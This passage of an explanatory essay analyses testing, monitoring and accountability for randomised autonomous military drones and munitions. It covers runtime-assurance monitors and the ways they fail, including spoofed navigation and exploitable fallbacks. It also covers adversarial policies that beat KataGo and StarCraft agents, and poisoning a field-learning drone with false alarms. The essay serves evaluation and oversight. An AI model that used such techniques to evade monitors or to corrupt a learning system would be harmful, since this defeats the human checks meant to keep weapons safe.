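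Testers therefore sample. They draw situations at random, roughly as often as they expect them to occur, and apply the rule of three to the whole sample. If situation *s* occurs with probability P(*s*) and the munition fails in it with probability *f*(*s*), then 3,000 clean trials put a limit on the average failure rate:

Σ P(*s*) *f*(*s*) < 1 in 1,000

An enemy can choose the situation rather than leave it to be drawn from P(*s*). Suppose the munition always attacks a lorry carrying long pipes if the lorry is parked under a camouflage net, which happens by chance on one sortie in 10,000. There is a 74% chance that 3,000 random trials will include no such lorry. The certificate would still be correct, because the average failure rate is only one in 10,000. But an enemy who discovers the weakness can park pipe lorries under nets every night, and the munition will fail every time. KataGo's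 blind spot was a weakness of the same kind.

Random behaviour also helps an enemy who can try the same decoy repeatedly. A deterministic munition that ignores a decoy once will ignore it again in the same conditions. If a random one attacks the decoy one time in 1,000, an enemy who sets it out on 1,000 sorties has a 63% chance of fooling the munition at least once.

### How much work randomness really adds

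Defenders of randomised systems can reply that testers already need statistics for deterministic ones. Outside a simulator, a drone's camera never records exactly the same image twice, and a small change in light can change what a learned policy does. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on testing AI-enabled weapons in realistic conditions, says that AI models are "often complex and stochastic" and tells testers to allow for differences between models trained on the same data.

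When testers draw situations at random, each trial either fails or doesn't, so the rule of three applies whether a failure comes from the weather or from the munition's own random choice. The probability of failure in a given situation, *f*(*s*), is always zero or one for a deterministic policy and can be anything from zero to one for a stochastic policy. Testers need the same 3,000 clean trials to bound the average of *f*(*s*) in either case.

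Randomness adds work when a tester is checking one particular situation. Suppose a programmer has fixed the fault with pipe lorries. If the policy is deterministic, replaying the recorded images once in a simulator shows whether the munition still attacks that lorry. If the policy is random, the programmer needs about 3,000 replays to show that the attack rate is below one in 1,000. That many trials are cheap in a simulator but very expensive with live munitions.

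Testers can save some of this effort by controlling the random choice. If a munition picks one of eight dive directions, they can make it use each one in turn, including any it would rarely choose. If all eight are acceptable, any mixture is too. But this works only when a system makes few choices, because a drone that picks one of eight directions ten times in a row can fly more than a billion routes.

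Testers also have to check that the machine follows its stated odds. They would need about 1,800 draws to estimate, to within two percentage points, how often the fence drone chooses a given sector. The software can make those draws in a moment, without the drone leaving the ground.

### A simple monitor around a complex policy

Engineers can avoid proving that a complicated policy is safe by giving it a simple guard and proving that the guard works. The guard enforces the operating envelope while the policy chooses freely inside it. For a patrol drone, this works as follows:

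1. Engineers write the limits on area, height, time and force as conditions that a computer can check.
2. Several times a second, the policy proposes an action, which it may have drawn at random.
3. A separate monitor predicts where that action would take the drone, and whether the drone could still stay inside the limits afterwards.
4. If it could, the monitor lets the action through. If it couldn't, the monitor substitutes a fallback that engineers have already verified, such as turning back towards the middle of the area.
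5. The monitor records each time it steps in.

Engineers call this runtime assurance. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating safety-critical engineering, traces it to the Simplex architecture, which Sha described in 2001, and cites later uses in aircraft flight control and spacecraft. Researchers who train policies by trial and error call a similar device a shield. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) describes a shield outside the learning program that filters the program's proposed actions, so engineers can use any learning method.

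The monitor and the fallback can be deterministic and short enough to trace from requirement to code, so certifiers can test them in the traditional way. The Department of Defense guidebook describes runtime assurance as a deterministic "wrapper" and says that, with a validated monitor, weaker evidence is enough to certify the rest of the system.

A monitor can also save a great many trials. Suppose the policy tries to leave its area on fewer than one sortie in 100, and the monitor misses fewer than one attempt in 100. The drone then leaves its area on fewer than one sortie in 10,000. Testers can support each claim with about 300 clean trials, whereas testing the drone as a whole would take about 30,000. However, the policy rarely tries to leave, so testers would have to stage the 300 attempts, and the calculation is valid only if the monitor catches real attempts as often as staged ones.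 (Combining the two claims also lowers the confidence, to about 90%.)

### Where monitors fail

A monitor enforces only the limits it was given. One that keeps a drone 100 metres from every school on its map won't protect a school that opened after the map was made. According to the guidebook, defining a safety boundary with many dimensions and checking it in real time is also a significant challenge.

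Bad sensor data can defeat the policy and the monitor together. If an enemy broadcasts a false satellite-navigation signal, the policy may fly the drone out of its area while the monitor calculates that the drone is still inside. A separate way of measuring position, such as matching the ground below to a stored map, would help. To enforce a limit on targets, the monitor would need to recognise a launcher, which is the task that made the policy hard to certify. A monitor could rely on the recognition software's confidence estimates, but *GURU* notes that these become less reliable when conditions differ from the training data, which is when an independent check matters most.

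The system also needs a fallback. In *Data-Driven Synthesis*, the shield works only while the system stays within a set of situations that the algorithm has already accepted as safe. If it leaves that set, the experimenters end the run or reset it. Operators can't reset a munition that a gust has blown over a village with ten seconds of fuel left.

An enemy can exploit the fallback as well, because it is the simplest and most repeatable part of the system. If the fence drone always turns back when another aircraft comes within 100 metres, a smuggler can fly a toy drone at it and cross while it is turning.

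The envelope may also be too small for the drone to move unpredictably. A drone flying at 30 metres a second that can accelerate sideways at 5 metres per second squared needs 30² ÷ 5, or 180 metres, to turn before it crosses a boundary straight ahead. If it travels another 15 metres between checks and its position may be wrong by 20 metres, a simple monitor has to keep it 215 metres from every edge. That leaves the drone about a third of an area one kilometre square, or 92% of an area ten kilometres square. A monitor that also considered the drone's heading would waste less space, but engineers would have more software to verify.

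Blocking actions makes the remaining ones easier to guess. Near a corner, the monitor might block five of the drone's eight possible directions. If the drone then draws again from the other three, the enemy's best guess is right one time in three instead of one time in eight. If the monitor replaces all five with the same turn back, the enemy can expect that turn five times in eight.

When a rule forbids an event entirely, a shield can enforce it without interfering with any policy that already obeys it. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) proves that no shield can do both when the rule instead limits the event's probability. Suppose the wind is equally likely to carry a drone to the north or south side of a village. A short cut on either side has a 1.6% risk of straying over houses, and the rule allows a 1% risk overall. A policy that takes the short cut only in the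 north, or only in the south, has a 0.8% overall risk, while one that takes it on both sides has a 1.6% risk and breaks the rule. A shield that monitors only the current flight can't distinguish these three policies, so it must either block acceptable flights or allow the third policy.

Absolute limits, such as those on area and time, are much easier to certify than limits on risk. A claim about how rarely a munition mistakes a lorry for a launcher, for example, needs statistical testing.

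### Replaying a random choice

Computers usually calculate random numbers from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. If a drone records its seed and everything it sensed, testers can rerun its software with that record and reproduce its random choices.

Testers can replay a failure with different random seeds to learn whether it was a rare event or the system usually fails in that situation. If a simulated munition hits a bus, for example, they can rerun the same situation 1,000 times, changing only the seed. Four hits would suggest that the munition has a small chance of failing there, while 900 would show that it usually does, which an enemy could exploit. Testers can also run old and new versions of a system on the same seeds, so that less of the difference between their results is due to chance.

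Reusing a random seed doesn't always reproduce a run exactly. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a software-checking tool, reports that fixing the seed of language models that help with such checks reduces the variation between runs, but differences in computing infrastructure may still change the output. A drone can have a similar problem if its processors add numbers in a different order on each run, because the rounding errors differ. Testers who recorded the action chosen at every step, as well as the seed, could see where a replay departed from the original run.

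The owner should use a new seed for each sortie and encrypt the log, because an enemy who obtained the seed for a patrol, along with the software, could calculate much of the drone's route. Testers should also keep their own seeds from the developers, who might otherwise tune the software to do well on them. DoD Manual 5000.101 similarly requires an independent test data set that testers don't share with developers.

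### Testing against an opponent

Random trials put an upper limit on a system's average failure rate. Testers learn little from them about the worst situation an enemy could create, so they also have to search for it deliberately through adversarial testing, or red-teaming. For a learned policy, they can train an opponent against a frozen copy of the policy, the method that beat KataGo.

A red team's report should state what access the opponent had to the system. A commander learns much more from "an opponent that had a working copy of the drone and practised on it 100,000 times evaded it in 40% of engagements" than from "the drone passed red-teaming".

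The two methods work best together. Testers can first let an opponent search for bad situations, then run 3,000 new trials in the worst one it finds. The trials must be new because a search picks out unlucky results as well as real weaknesses. If a munition fails 1% of the time in each of 100 situations, and testers try each situation ten times, about ten situations will show at least one failure and appear to have a failure rate of 10% or more.

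Even then, testers can't be sure they have found the worst situation. The monitor matters here because its limits are supposed to hold whatever the enemy does, provided its sensors work.

### Current practice

Aviation has gone furthest in fitting learned components into formal certification, but only where the consequences of failure are limited. The industry grades software by the harm its failure could cause, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect on safety). According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), a paper on certifying neural networks, developers have shown that conventional methods can work up to level C for a few uses, such as recognising runway signs. Higher levels need methods designed for AI. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for developing learned components, known in Europe as ED-324, with a target date of December 2026.

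The American military's 2025 guidebook recommends statistical test design, runtime assurance, and adversarial testing with simulated enemies and AI. It acknowledges that testers' assumptions about an enemy may not match real threats. Its section on adversarial testing gives no measure of exploitability, so a tester can follow it without reporting how badly a trained opponent could beat the system.

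DoD Manual 5000.101, as issued in December 2024, excludes reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that produced most of the game-playing and drone policies that researchers have exploited. The department planned to extend the manual once its test procedures for reinforcement learning had matured.

Other bodies are still preparing adversarial tests. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* reports that the Pentagon asked companies to propose, by March 2026, tools for evaluating AI models, including adversarial evaluations and benchmarks that are hard to game. In August 2026 the German research institute fortiss proposed to establish adversarial testing for military software in 2026 and 2027 and to demonstrate step-by-step certification between 2027 and 2029. Its white paper in *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) argues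 that civilian methods still need testing under hostile conditions.

The United States has cut the staff who would do some of this work. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) summarises a GAO report on the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. Staffing had partly recovered to 45 by that September, but the number of weapons programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some of the programmes no longer overseen had finished testing or ended. The remaining staff told GAO that they lacked expertise in electronic warfare, which testers need to check whether a false signal can defeat a monitor. GAO found a higher risk of undetected faults, but no confirmed case of one reaching troops.

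*The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* (Schmidt and Guertin, 2025) calls for the department to rebuild its test workforce and combine it with new automated tools. Schmidt and Guertin were the office's last two directors and are obviously attached to it, but the number of trials needed supports their argument. Simulators can run the thousands of trials, but people still have to decide which situations to simulate and whether the simulator is realistic.

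Some faults will be too rare to find before a system enters service, so the guidebook also recommends monitoring and red-teaming it afterwards. This doesn't always happen. In October 2026 GAO reported on ten Pentagon AI projects, and KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says officials on three of them didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use.

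The Pentagon also plans to use "competitions, exercises and combat performance" to decide which autonomous weapons to buy in quantity and which to cut. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* describes the October 2026 letter in which the officials running the new programme set out this plan. Competitions will reveal a system's exploitable weaknesses only if some competitors have had time to study it and are trying to beat it.

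## Oversight and accountability when chance chose the action

Testers can run a randomised system thousands of times before an army accepts it, but the operator supervising it in the field sees each flight only once. An investigator who has to explain a strike that went wrong also has only one flight to examine.

### Telling a random move from a fault

Suppose a patrol drone turns off its path. If its policy is deterministic and the operator knows the route, the turn is a sign of trouble. The drone may have a fault, an intruder may have taken control, or its software may have mistaken a barn for a launcher. Now suppose the policy also turns the drone off its path at random on 20% of its legs, while faults do so on only one leg in 1,000. About 199 of every 200 such turns will then be harmless, and an operator who investigates each one will soon stop checking.

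Faults that remove an option take longer to show up. A fault might stop the fence drone, which picks one of four sectors at random every 15 minutes, from ever visiting the fourth. On a fixed rota, the operator would notice within an hour. With random draws, even a healthy drone goes 11 or more draws without visiting the fourth sector about once a day. To limit false alarms to about one every three months, the operator would have to wait for 27 draws without a visit, which takes nearly seven hours.

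The drone could instead report each draw immediately, so that the operator can check that it flies to the sector it drew. It could also mark which moves came from a draw and which responded to something its software had detected, so that an operator who saw it circling a barn would know whether chance had sent it there.

An intruder could fake these reports. *CSAR* (Backes, Druschel and colleagues, 2009) addresses a similar problem in computer networks, where an auditor wants to check that a machine makes its choices at random. The auditor needs the machine's seed to check its past choices, but the seed would also let the auditor predict every future one.

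The solution uses a calculation that is easy in one direction and practically impossible in the other without a secret. In a toy version, the public numbers are 33 and 5, and a chain of numbers starts at 5. The next number is 14, because 14 cubed leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. The one after that is 20, because 20 cubed leaves a remainder of 14. Anyone can check these steps by cubing, but finding the next number quickly requires knowing that 33 is 3 × 11. If 33 is replaced with a number hundreds of digits long, only the machine that holds the factors can extend the chain. The machine scrambles each number to produce a random choice, and others can verify the choice by checking the chain.

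An operator's console could use this method to confirm every draw a drone had made, and an enemy who stole the console would learn nothing about the next draw. An enemy who captured the drone's secret could predict its later draws but could not change them without failing the check. The method also takes little computing time. Backes and colleagues' computers produced each number in under 20 millionths of a second, although engineers would now use longer keys.

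### What an investigator needs to know

A proof that a number was random doesn't show that the drone used it properly. To reconstruct an action, an investigator also needs to know which options the drone was choosing between.

| Record | What the investigator can check |
|---|---|
| Sensor inputs and their times | What the drone was responding to |
| Permitted actions at that moment | Whether the action came from the approved list |
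| Probability of each action | Whether the odds were the approved ones |
| The draw and its proof | Whether chance really picked the action |
| Software version, orders and approvals | Who set the list and the odds |
| Cancelled draws and human overrides | Whether somebody kept drawing until they got the result they wanted |

The last row matters because a computer can repeat a random draw almost instantly. An officer who wants the drones to take a valley that has a one-in-ten chance of being chosen needs ten draws on average, and can then produce a genuine record of the draw he wanted.

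Without a record of the random draw, an investigator can learn almost nothing from one flight through the valley, because a single such flight is consistent with the stated odds. A series of flights provides more evidence. If drones took the valley on 12 of 40 raids, the investigator should be suspicious, because the stated odds would produce that many valley flights less than once in 2,000 such series.

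In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) propose a tamper-evident record for fleets of robots in factories and warehouses. Each command carries its sender's digital signature and cites the earlier commands that prompted it. The system regularly seals a batch of commands with a code that depends on everything in the batch and on the previous seal, so nobody can alter an old entry undetected. A missing entry makes a finding about the cause of an accident less certain but never clears anyone. A supervisor who failed to order a required halt can also count as a cause.

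Du and Chen tested the method on language models solving maths problems and on a benchmark based on public records of robot accidents. It assigned no blame in genuine accidents, while the rival methods always assigned some. The method's guarantees assume that nobody steals a signing key and that all commands travel through the recorded channel. Neither assumption is safe in war, where drones can be captured and officers can shout orders. A munition also destroys its log when it explodes. It could transmit the log during flight, but the signal might be jammed or reveal the munition's position. Its crew could at least leave a sealed copy of the seed and the odds at headquarters before launch.

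### Secret odds and public suspicion

*Randomization and Fair Judgment in Law and Science* (2020), a paper on official lotteries, sets four tests. The results should occur with the prescribed probabilities, nobody should be able to predict or influence a draw, the whole procedure should be public, and any misuse should be traceable. An army can meet all of these except publicity. *A Fair, Traceable, Auditable and Participatory Randomization Tool for Legal Systems* (2020) notes that when courts use draws that can't be audited, people commonly become suspicious if the results look uneven, even if nobody meant any harm. Villagers are likely to react the same way if drones use their valley more often than the next one.

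In *Accountable Algorithms* (2012), a Princeton CITP blog post about random airport searches, the computer scientist Ed Felten described a way to keep a draw secret beforehand and let people check it afterwards. Each morning, officials seal a secret number in an envelope and then roll dice in public. The sum is the day's key, which a published formula uses to decide which passengers to search. Passengers can't predict the result because they don't know the secret number, and officials can't rig it because they sealed that number before the dice were rolled. At the end of the day, the officials open the envelope, and anyone can repeat the calculation. Felten points out that this detects cheating but doesn't prevent it. A drone unit could use the same method, with an inspector from outside its chain of command rolling the dice.

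The inspector would still need to see the odds, which the army may want to keep secret. Secrecy often protects them less than it seems to, because an enemy who watches long enough can estimate them anyway. In another post, Princeton CITP concedes that a passenger on a secret list to be searched every time could discover this within a few trips. The list of permitted actions is more sensitive, since it shows the enemy where the drones never go. An army could show that list only to investigators with security clearance, and release the old odds once it has stopped using them.

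States disagree even about whether they must have internal mechanisms for dealing with incidents in their own use of autonomous weapons. The chair's August 2026 text in Geneva said they must. According to the United Nations transcript, Russia wanted the paragraph removed as interference in states' internal affairs. Pakistan replied that the paragraph left each state to design its own mechanism, and that customary law already requires states to investigate credible allegations of serious violations. Neither position would give a bereaved family access to the probabilities the weapon used to choose its action.

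### Whether chance leaves nobody responsible

People usually blame someone for harm he chose, or foresaw and could have prevented. If a drone picks its route at random in flight, nobody chose that route or could have foreseen it. It seems to follow that nobody is to blame if civilians die because of the route. The Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, describes a similar problem with opaque software, where an error nobody can explain might count as unforeseeable.

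The argument wrongly requires foresight of the particular outcome. The person who listed the routes and set the odds could foresee the risk. Suppose a commander uses a random draw that sends her guards to the airfield 5 days in 7, and the enemy burns the fuel depot on a day when it is unguarded. Her superiors can ask whether 5 in 7 was a sensible choice, and that morning's draw doesn't affect the answer. Wood and Rebera similarly write that using an unpredictable system may be negligent if its users can foresee dangerous outcomes. The August text in Geneva also stated that responsibility cannot be transferred to machines, which Pakistan's delegate said states had agreed on for years.

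This reply works best when a person wrote down the odds and signed them. The odds in a learned policy come from training and vary with the situation, and perhaps nobody has ever looked at them. Officials still have to answer for fielding such a policy on the strength of its test results, but nobody knowingly accepted the odds it used on the day. A deterministic neural network has the same problem, so the gap in accountability comes more from opacity than from chance. *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*, by the campaign group Article 36, proposes a legal requirement that people be able to understand how a weapon works, which would rule out some systems but easily allow a short written lottery.

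### Choosing among equal targets by lot

Suppose an enemy depends on three bridges, and destroying any one would delay his supplies by two days. All three are lawful targets, and the commander expects no civilian harm from striking any of them. She has the computer pick one at random so the enemy can't concentrate his air defences.

It is hard to fault a random choice between equally acceptable targets. Article 57(3) of Additional Protocol I requires attackers who can choose between objectives offering a similar military advantage to pick the one likely to endanger civilians least. When the danger is equal, the article leaves the choice open. Philosophers often defend lotteries for such choices because, when good reasons don't settle the matter, a lottery can keep bad reasons from doing so. An officer might otherwise pick a bridge because the town beside it shelled his men last week.

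Choosing by random draw fits poorly with military training. Haywood's *Military Decision and Game Theory* (1954) described American doctrine as telling a commander to select the course of action with the greatest promise of success, given what the enemy could do to oppose it. An officer trained that way expects to defend one course as the best. In the bridge example, she has to defend the claim that all three were equally good, which an investigator can check against the estimates she had at the time.

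### When the draw kills civilians

In the earlier example of the three valleys, the planners expected crashing drones to kill five people in the southern valley and nobody in the northern one. Suppose the officer gives the southern valley a one-in-ten chance, that valley is drawn, and five villagers die.

A lottery can be a fair way to decide who bears an unavoidable danger, for instance between two villages of the same size. It is a poor excuse here, because the northern valley was empty. Unless the commander had a good enough military reason to include the southern valley, it should not have been an option.

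Du and Chen's method separates four questions: what duty a person had, whether he breached it, whether the breach caused the outcome, and how much harm followed. An officer who wrongly puts the southern valley on the list breaches his duty every night, including the nine nights in ten when the drones go elsewhere and the breach harms nobody. If investigators look only at nights when people die, they will punish the unlucky officers and miss most of the bad decisions.

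Criminal law handles risk less well. The statute of the International Criminal Court makes it a crime to launch an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the military advantage. Prosecutors would struggle to show that an officer who accepted a one-in-ten chance of such harm knew it would happen. They would have the same difficulty with an artillery officer who took a similar risk with inaccurate shells. The state remains responsible for what its forces do, and its own military law can punish negligence.

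Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is criminally liable for crimes committed by forces under her control if she knew or should have known about them and failed to take the steps within her power to prevent or punish them. The doctrine doesn't cover a drone's own mistakes, because a drone can't commit a crime, but it does cover a commander who learns that her officers are setting unlawful odds and leaves those odds in place.

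Randomness can give a commander an excuse for not noticing that a munition errs more often than expected. Suppose she approved it because tests suggested that it would strike the wrong object once in 1,000 sorties, and it has now done so three times in 500. She could call this bad luck, but a munition that met the approved rate would make three or more errors in 500 sorties only about one time in 70. If the approval states the expected rate and how many errors will ground the munition, she can't plausibly claim that she had no warning.

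The simplest protection is to follow the rule suggested for the valleys and list only routes the commander would approve individually. A lawyer can check a short list before the mission.

### Keeping chance out of the decision to fire

Randomising a drone's route, height and timing does much less harm than randomising its decision to use force. If a drone held its fire only nine times in ten when a soldier raised his hands, nobody could safely surrender to it. Soldiers and civilians need it to respond the same way every time.

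Choosing targets at random also can't make up for missing evidence. Suppose the software estimates a 60% chance that each of ten lorries is a launcher. If it fires at six of them picked at random, each target still has a 40% chance of not being a launcher. Random selection doesn't help attackers meet their duty to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective.

A random decision to hold fire is easier to defend than a random decision to attack, because the law doesn't oblige anyone to attack. A drone might randomly spare one launcher in five to make its limits harder for an adversary to infer. But an operator who sees the drone ignore a launcher then needs the log to find out whether the drone is broken.

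### Supervisors with habits

Human supervision can be the most predictable part of the system. Operators might change shifts at six, approve requests faster after a quiet night, and look closely only at flights that trigger an alarm. An enemy who learns this can send lorries just before six, or trigger false alarms until operators stop responding. *Human Factors Reshape Adversarial Analysis in Human-AI Decision-Making Systems* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2025) argues that users relax their checks after an AI system gets its first few tasks right. Its simulations suggest that an attacker gains more by timing attacks well than by attacking often, but the study did not test this on real operators.

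Giving an operator a veto doesn't solve the problem. Wood and Rebera warn that a person supervising a system may not understand it well enough, or react quickly enough, to step in. The operator's vetoes can also become predictable. If the operator always cancels flights through the southern valley, the enemy can stop guarding it, whatever odds the software gives that route.

Supervisors can randomise their checks. If an inspector reviews one in ten flight logs, chosen at random, an abuse repeated on 30 flights has only a 4% chance of escaping review. An officer who knows that the inspector always reviews Monday's flights can avoid review by committing the abuse on other days. Airport X-ray machines already insert images of fake weapons at unpredictable moments to keep screeners alert, and a drone operator's console could insert fake faults for the same purpose.

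Inspectors should vary the timing of their inspections but apply the same standard each time. Two officers who set the same probabilities for a system's actions should get the same verdict, even if chance led to civilian deaths in only one case.

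## Updating models in the field faster than adversaries learn

An adversary who has learned how a drone behaves can use that knowledge only until the behaviour changes. The owner can replace the model that controls each drone in the fleet with a newly trained one, or approve several models and rotate among them, for example by drawing one at random before each sortie. The owner can also let the drones keep learning during operations. Replacement and rotation let a person check every model before it flies, but a drone that learns in the field may act on a change nobody has checked.

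### How long a system is exposed

Suppose an enemy needs *L* days to find an exploit, the owner replaces the model every *T* days, and each replacement removes the exploit. The enemy then has a working exploit for the last *T* − *L* days of every cycle:

share of time exposed = 1 − *L*/*T*, or zero if *T* is no longer than *L*

If an exploit takes 10 days to find and models change every 30 days, the system is exposed 67% of the time. If they change every 14 days, it is exposed 29% of the time, and if they change every 10 days, it is never exposed. "Exposed" means the enemy has an exploit, though he may not use it every day and it may not work every time.

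Review and retesting limit how short *T*, the time between model changes, can be. If they take 21 days and the owner handles one update at a time, *T* is at least 21 days and the system is exposed at least 52% of the time. Two review teams working in parallel could release a model every 10½ days and cut the exposure to about 5%. But each model would still be 21 days old when it reached the field, so it could not counter any trick the enemy had found in the meantime.

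Regular updates leave a system exposed for less time than updates made only after the owner notices an exploit, because the next review starts before anyone knows what is wrong. If an owner who waits needs five days to notice that the enemy has an exploit and 21 more to review the fix, the system is safe for 10 days and exposed for 26, or 72% of the time.

The time an enemy needs also varies with luck. The last column below assumes that an enemy has the same chance of finding an exploit each day and takes 10 days on average.

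| Days between updates | Exposed, if finding an exploit always takes 10 days | Exposed, if it takes 10 days on average |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 28% |
| 14 | 29% | 46% |
| 21 | 52% | 58% |
| 30 | 67% | 68% |

Frequent updates help a good deal, but no schedule removes the exposure entirely, because the enemy sometimes gets lucky and finds an exploit on the first day.

### Whether an update removes the exploit

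These figures assume that a new model lacks the old weakness and that the enemy must start over. The best test of these assumptions is the contest between the Go program KataGo and the ring attack.

KataGo's developers began training it on ring positions in December 2022, but a retrained attacker still won 47% of its games against a version from May 2023. By December 2023, the network had trained on such positions for more than twice as long. Tseng and colleagues beat that version with another retrained attacker. The developers added positions from the new attacks in February 2024, but a further attacker beat the network they released that May.

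Tseng and colleagues also tried two defences of their own. In each of nine rounds of the first, the defender played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then the attacker trained against the improved defender. In the second, they replaced KataGo's neural network with one of a different type. The table shows how new attackers did against each defence. The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board* (2024), a plain-language summary of the research.

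| Defended program | Positions it examined per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds, against the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds, against a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds, against the same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
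| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

With a modest amount of search, the nine-round defender beat the previous round's attacker more than 95% of the time and kept its defences against the earlier ones, but it lost to the next variation. Every attacker in the series used a ring, and the rings differed in size, position or the stones inside them in ways a person would hardly notice. People can easily teach a novice to defend against all of them, but the program seems to have learned each kind of ring separately.

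Retraining did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker needed less than 5% of the defender's training compute to win most games when the defender examined 512 positions per move. When the defender examined 4,096, the attacker's win rate stalled at 4% after 1,401 days of computing on a single processor. Wang and colleagues think it plausible that much more training of this kind would make exploiting KataGo require an impractical amount of compute, and Tseng and colleagues suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program fully. But over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to stop them.

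Later evidence from StarCraft II is no more encouraging. Peng and colleagues used neutral units to disrupt one side, then retrained that side on one map while keeping the attackers' policy fixed. They concluded that simple retraining was not an adequate defence, whereas in Go it had at least stopped a fixed attacker. They also tried an existing defence that alters the environment. In one version, the defended side won 44% of the time under attack, compared with 82% without an attack. In the other, it won 6%, compared with 100%.

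The exposure model should also include the time an adversary takes to repair an old exploit after an update. Wang and colleagues' attacker needed about half its original training to regain roughly half its original win rate. If repairs take five days instead of ten, a system that changes models every 14 days is exposed 64% of the time, up from 29%, and one that changes every 21 days is exposed 76% of the time.

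The Go experiments probably overstate how quickly an enemy in the field could repair an exploit. The attackers in those experiments could query each new version of the program immediately, whereas an enemy who found his exploit by practising on a captured drone has an outdated copy after the update and must capture another drone or learn from encounters. Updating therefore does more damage to an enemy who depends on a copy than to one who understands the weakness in general terms, like the Go player who used the ring attack by hand against several programs. If a munition is retrained to ignore pipe lorries under camouflage nets, an enemy who understands the weakness will first try covering the lorries with tarpaulins instead.

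### Rotating among several models

An owner with three approved models can use them one after another or mix them. Suppose the enemy needs 10 days of contact with each model to find its weakness. If the owner flies each model for 30 days in turn, the enemy knows the weakness of the model in use for 20 of every 30 days, or 67% of the time. If she picks one at random each day for 90 days, the enemy meets each model on about a third of the days and finds all three weaknesses by about day 30. The system is then exposed for the remaining 60 days, again about 67% of the time. Under these assumptions, mixing the models leaves the system exposed for about as long as using them in turn.

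Fielding a mix of models still helps after the enemy has found the exploits, because he has to guess which model he is facing. If there are three equally common models, each trick works on only one, and he can't tell the models apart, he will guess right one time in three. A distinctive habit, such as always climbing before turning, may give a model away. Mixing can also slow his learning if he can't sort his records by model, since he may blame the weather when a trick works on some nights and fails on others.

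Rotating models fails if they share a weakness. In the nine-round experiment, an attacker trained against the newest defender usually beat the older ones as well, so bringing back an older model may gain nothing. Wang and colleagues found that an attack that beat KataGo's latest network did not work well against a much earlier one, and an attack on the early network did not work well against later ones. But the early network was also a weaker player. An owner who wants models that are both good and different may have to pay separate teams to build them from different data, then measure how often the same attack beats two of them.

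The strongest argument for having several models is that lawyers and testers can examine them before a war. Reviewing six models one at a time, at 21 days each, takes about four months. The owner can then keep them in reserve and release a new one every 10 days, which covers the first 60 days of fighting if their weaknesses differ. The owner should load only the current model on the drones, because a captured drone would otherwise reveal the whole reserve. The reserve models also become outdated, since they were not trained on data about the enemy's latest equipment.

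### Learning during operations

A system that learns in the field doesn't have to wait for review. If a drone corrects its behaviour one day after an exploit first works, and the enemy then takes five days to find another, the drone is exposed for one day in six, or 17% of the time. If noticing the problem took five days and reviewing the fix took 21, the drone would be exposed for 26 days in 31, or 84% of the time. One possible way to make a Go program robust, according to Tseng and colleagues, is to update it while its opponent is still learning.

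The enemy supplies much of the data the drone learns from, so it can corrupt that data to change the drone's behaviour without breaking into the drone. Security researchers call this poisoning.

Suppose the fence drone investigates noises and, for each sector, estimates the chance that a noise comes from an intruder. The estimate starts at 50%, and the drone stops investigating a sector once the estimate falls below 20%. Each false alarm reduces the estimate by a fraction α of its current value, so after *n* false alarms it is 0.5 × (1 − α)<sup>*n*</sup>.

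| How fast the drone learns (α) | False alarms needed before it ignores the sector |
|---|---|
| 1% | 92 |
| 5% | 18 |
| 20% | 5 |

If a border drone learns from false alarms, a smuggler can throw stones at one section of fence until the drone stops coming, then cross there. The drone's sensors work correctly throughout, and it learns accurately from the noises he makes. If it learns quickly enough to catch up with a new smuggling method in a few nights, a smuggler can also retrain it in a single evening.

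If fifty drones pool what they learn, a smuggler who throws eighteen stones at one fence could teach all fifty to ignore similar noises. If each drone learns separately, the smuggler has to repeat the work at every fence, but the owner soon has fifty different policies, none of them tested. An investigator would also need a copy of the policy the drone was running at the time of the incident.

Owners can reduce the damage by restricting what the drone may learn. The fence drone could have to investigate a random selection of at least one noise in four in every sector, whatever its estimate. The smuggler would face at least a one in four chance of a visit even after all his stone-throwing. The owner could also replay a fixed set of recorded intrusions each night and undo the day's learning if the drone misses any of them. Or the drones could send their records to headquarters, where an analyst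 might notice that one sector had become unusually noisy before approving any update. This is much safer, but approval takes time, and the owner has to send out updates again.

Learning which targets to attack is harder still, because the munition needs feedback on whether it chose correctly. It can record that it hit a lorry, but often nobody can check whether the lorry was a launcher. If a large explosion counts as confirmation, an enemy can pack a decoy with fuel and train the munition to attack more decoys.

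### How fast armed forces update now

In their August 2026 white paper, Sofia and colleagues describe a "lifecycle paradox" in which armed forces buy hardware over decades, while software patches follow a cycle of weeks to months and AI models can change within hours. Until recently, European procurement treated 10 to 20 years as an acceptable time to acquire a system. They cite field experience from Ukraine as evidence that quickly updating software and the behavior of autonomous systems, as with AI-assisted drone navigation, can influence battlefield results within months rather than years.

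European governments are trying to field technology faster. The EU's €115 million AGILE fund is meant to award grants within four months and get technology to troops within one to three years. That is fast for new equipment, but the exposure model concerns changes to equipment that troops already have, where the useful interval may be a week or two. Models can technically be updated in hours, but an army can benefit from that speed only if it has decided beforehand which changes need a new review.

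### When a changed weapon needs a new review

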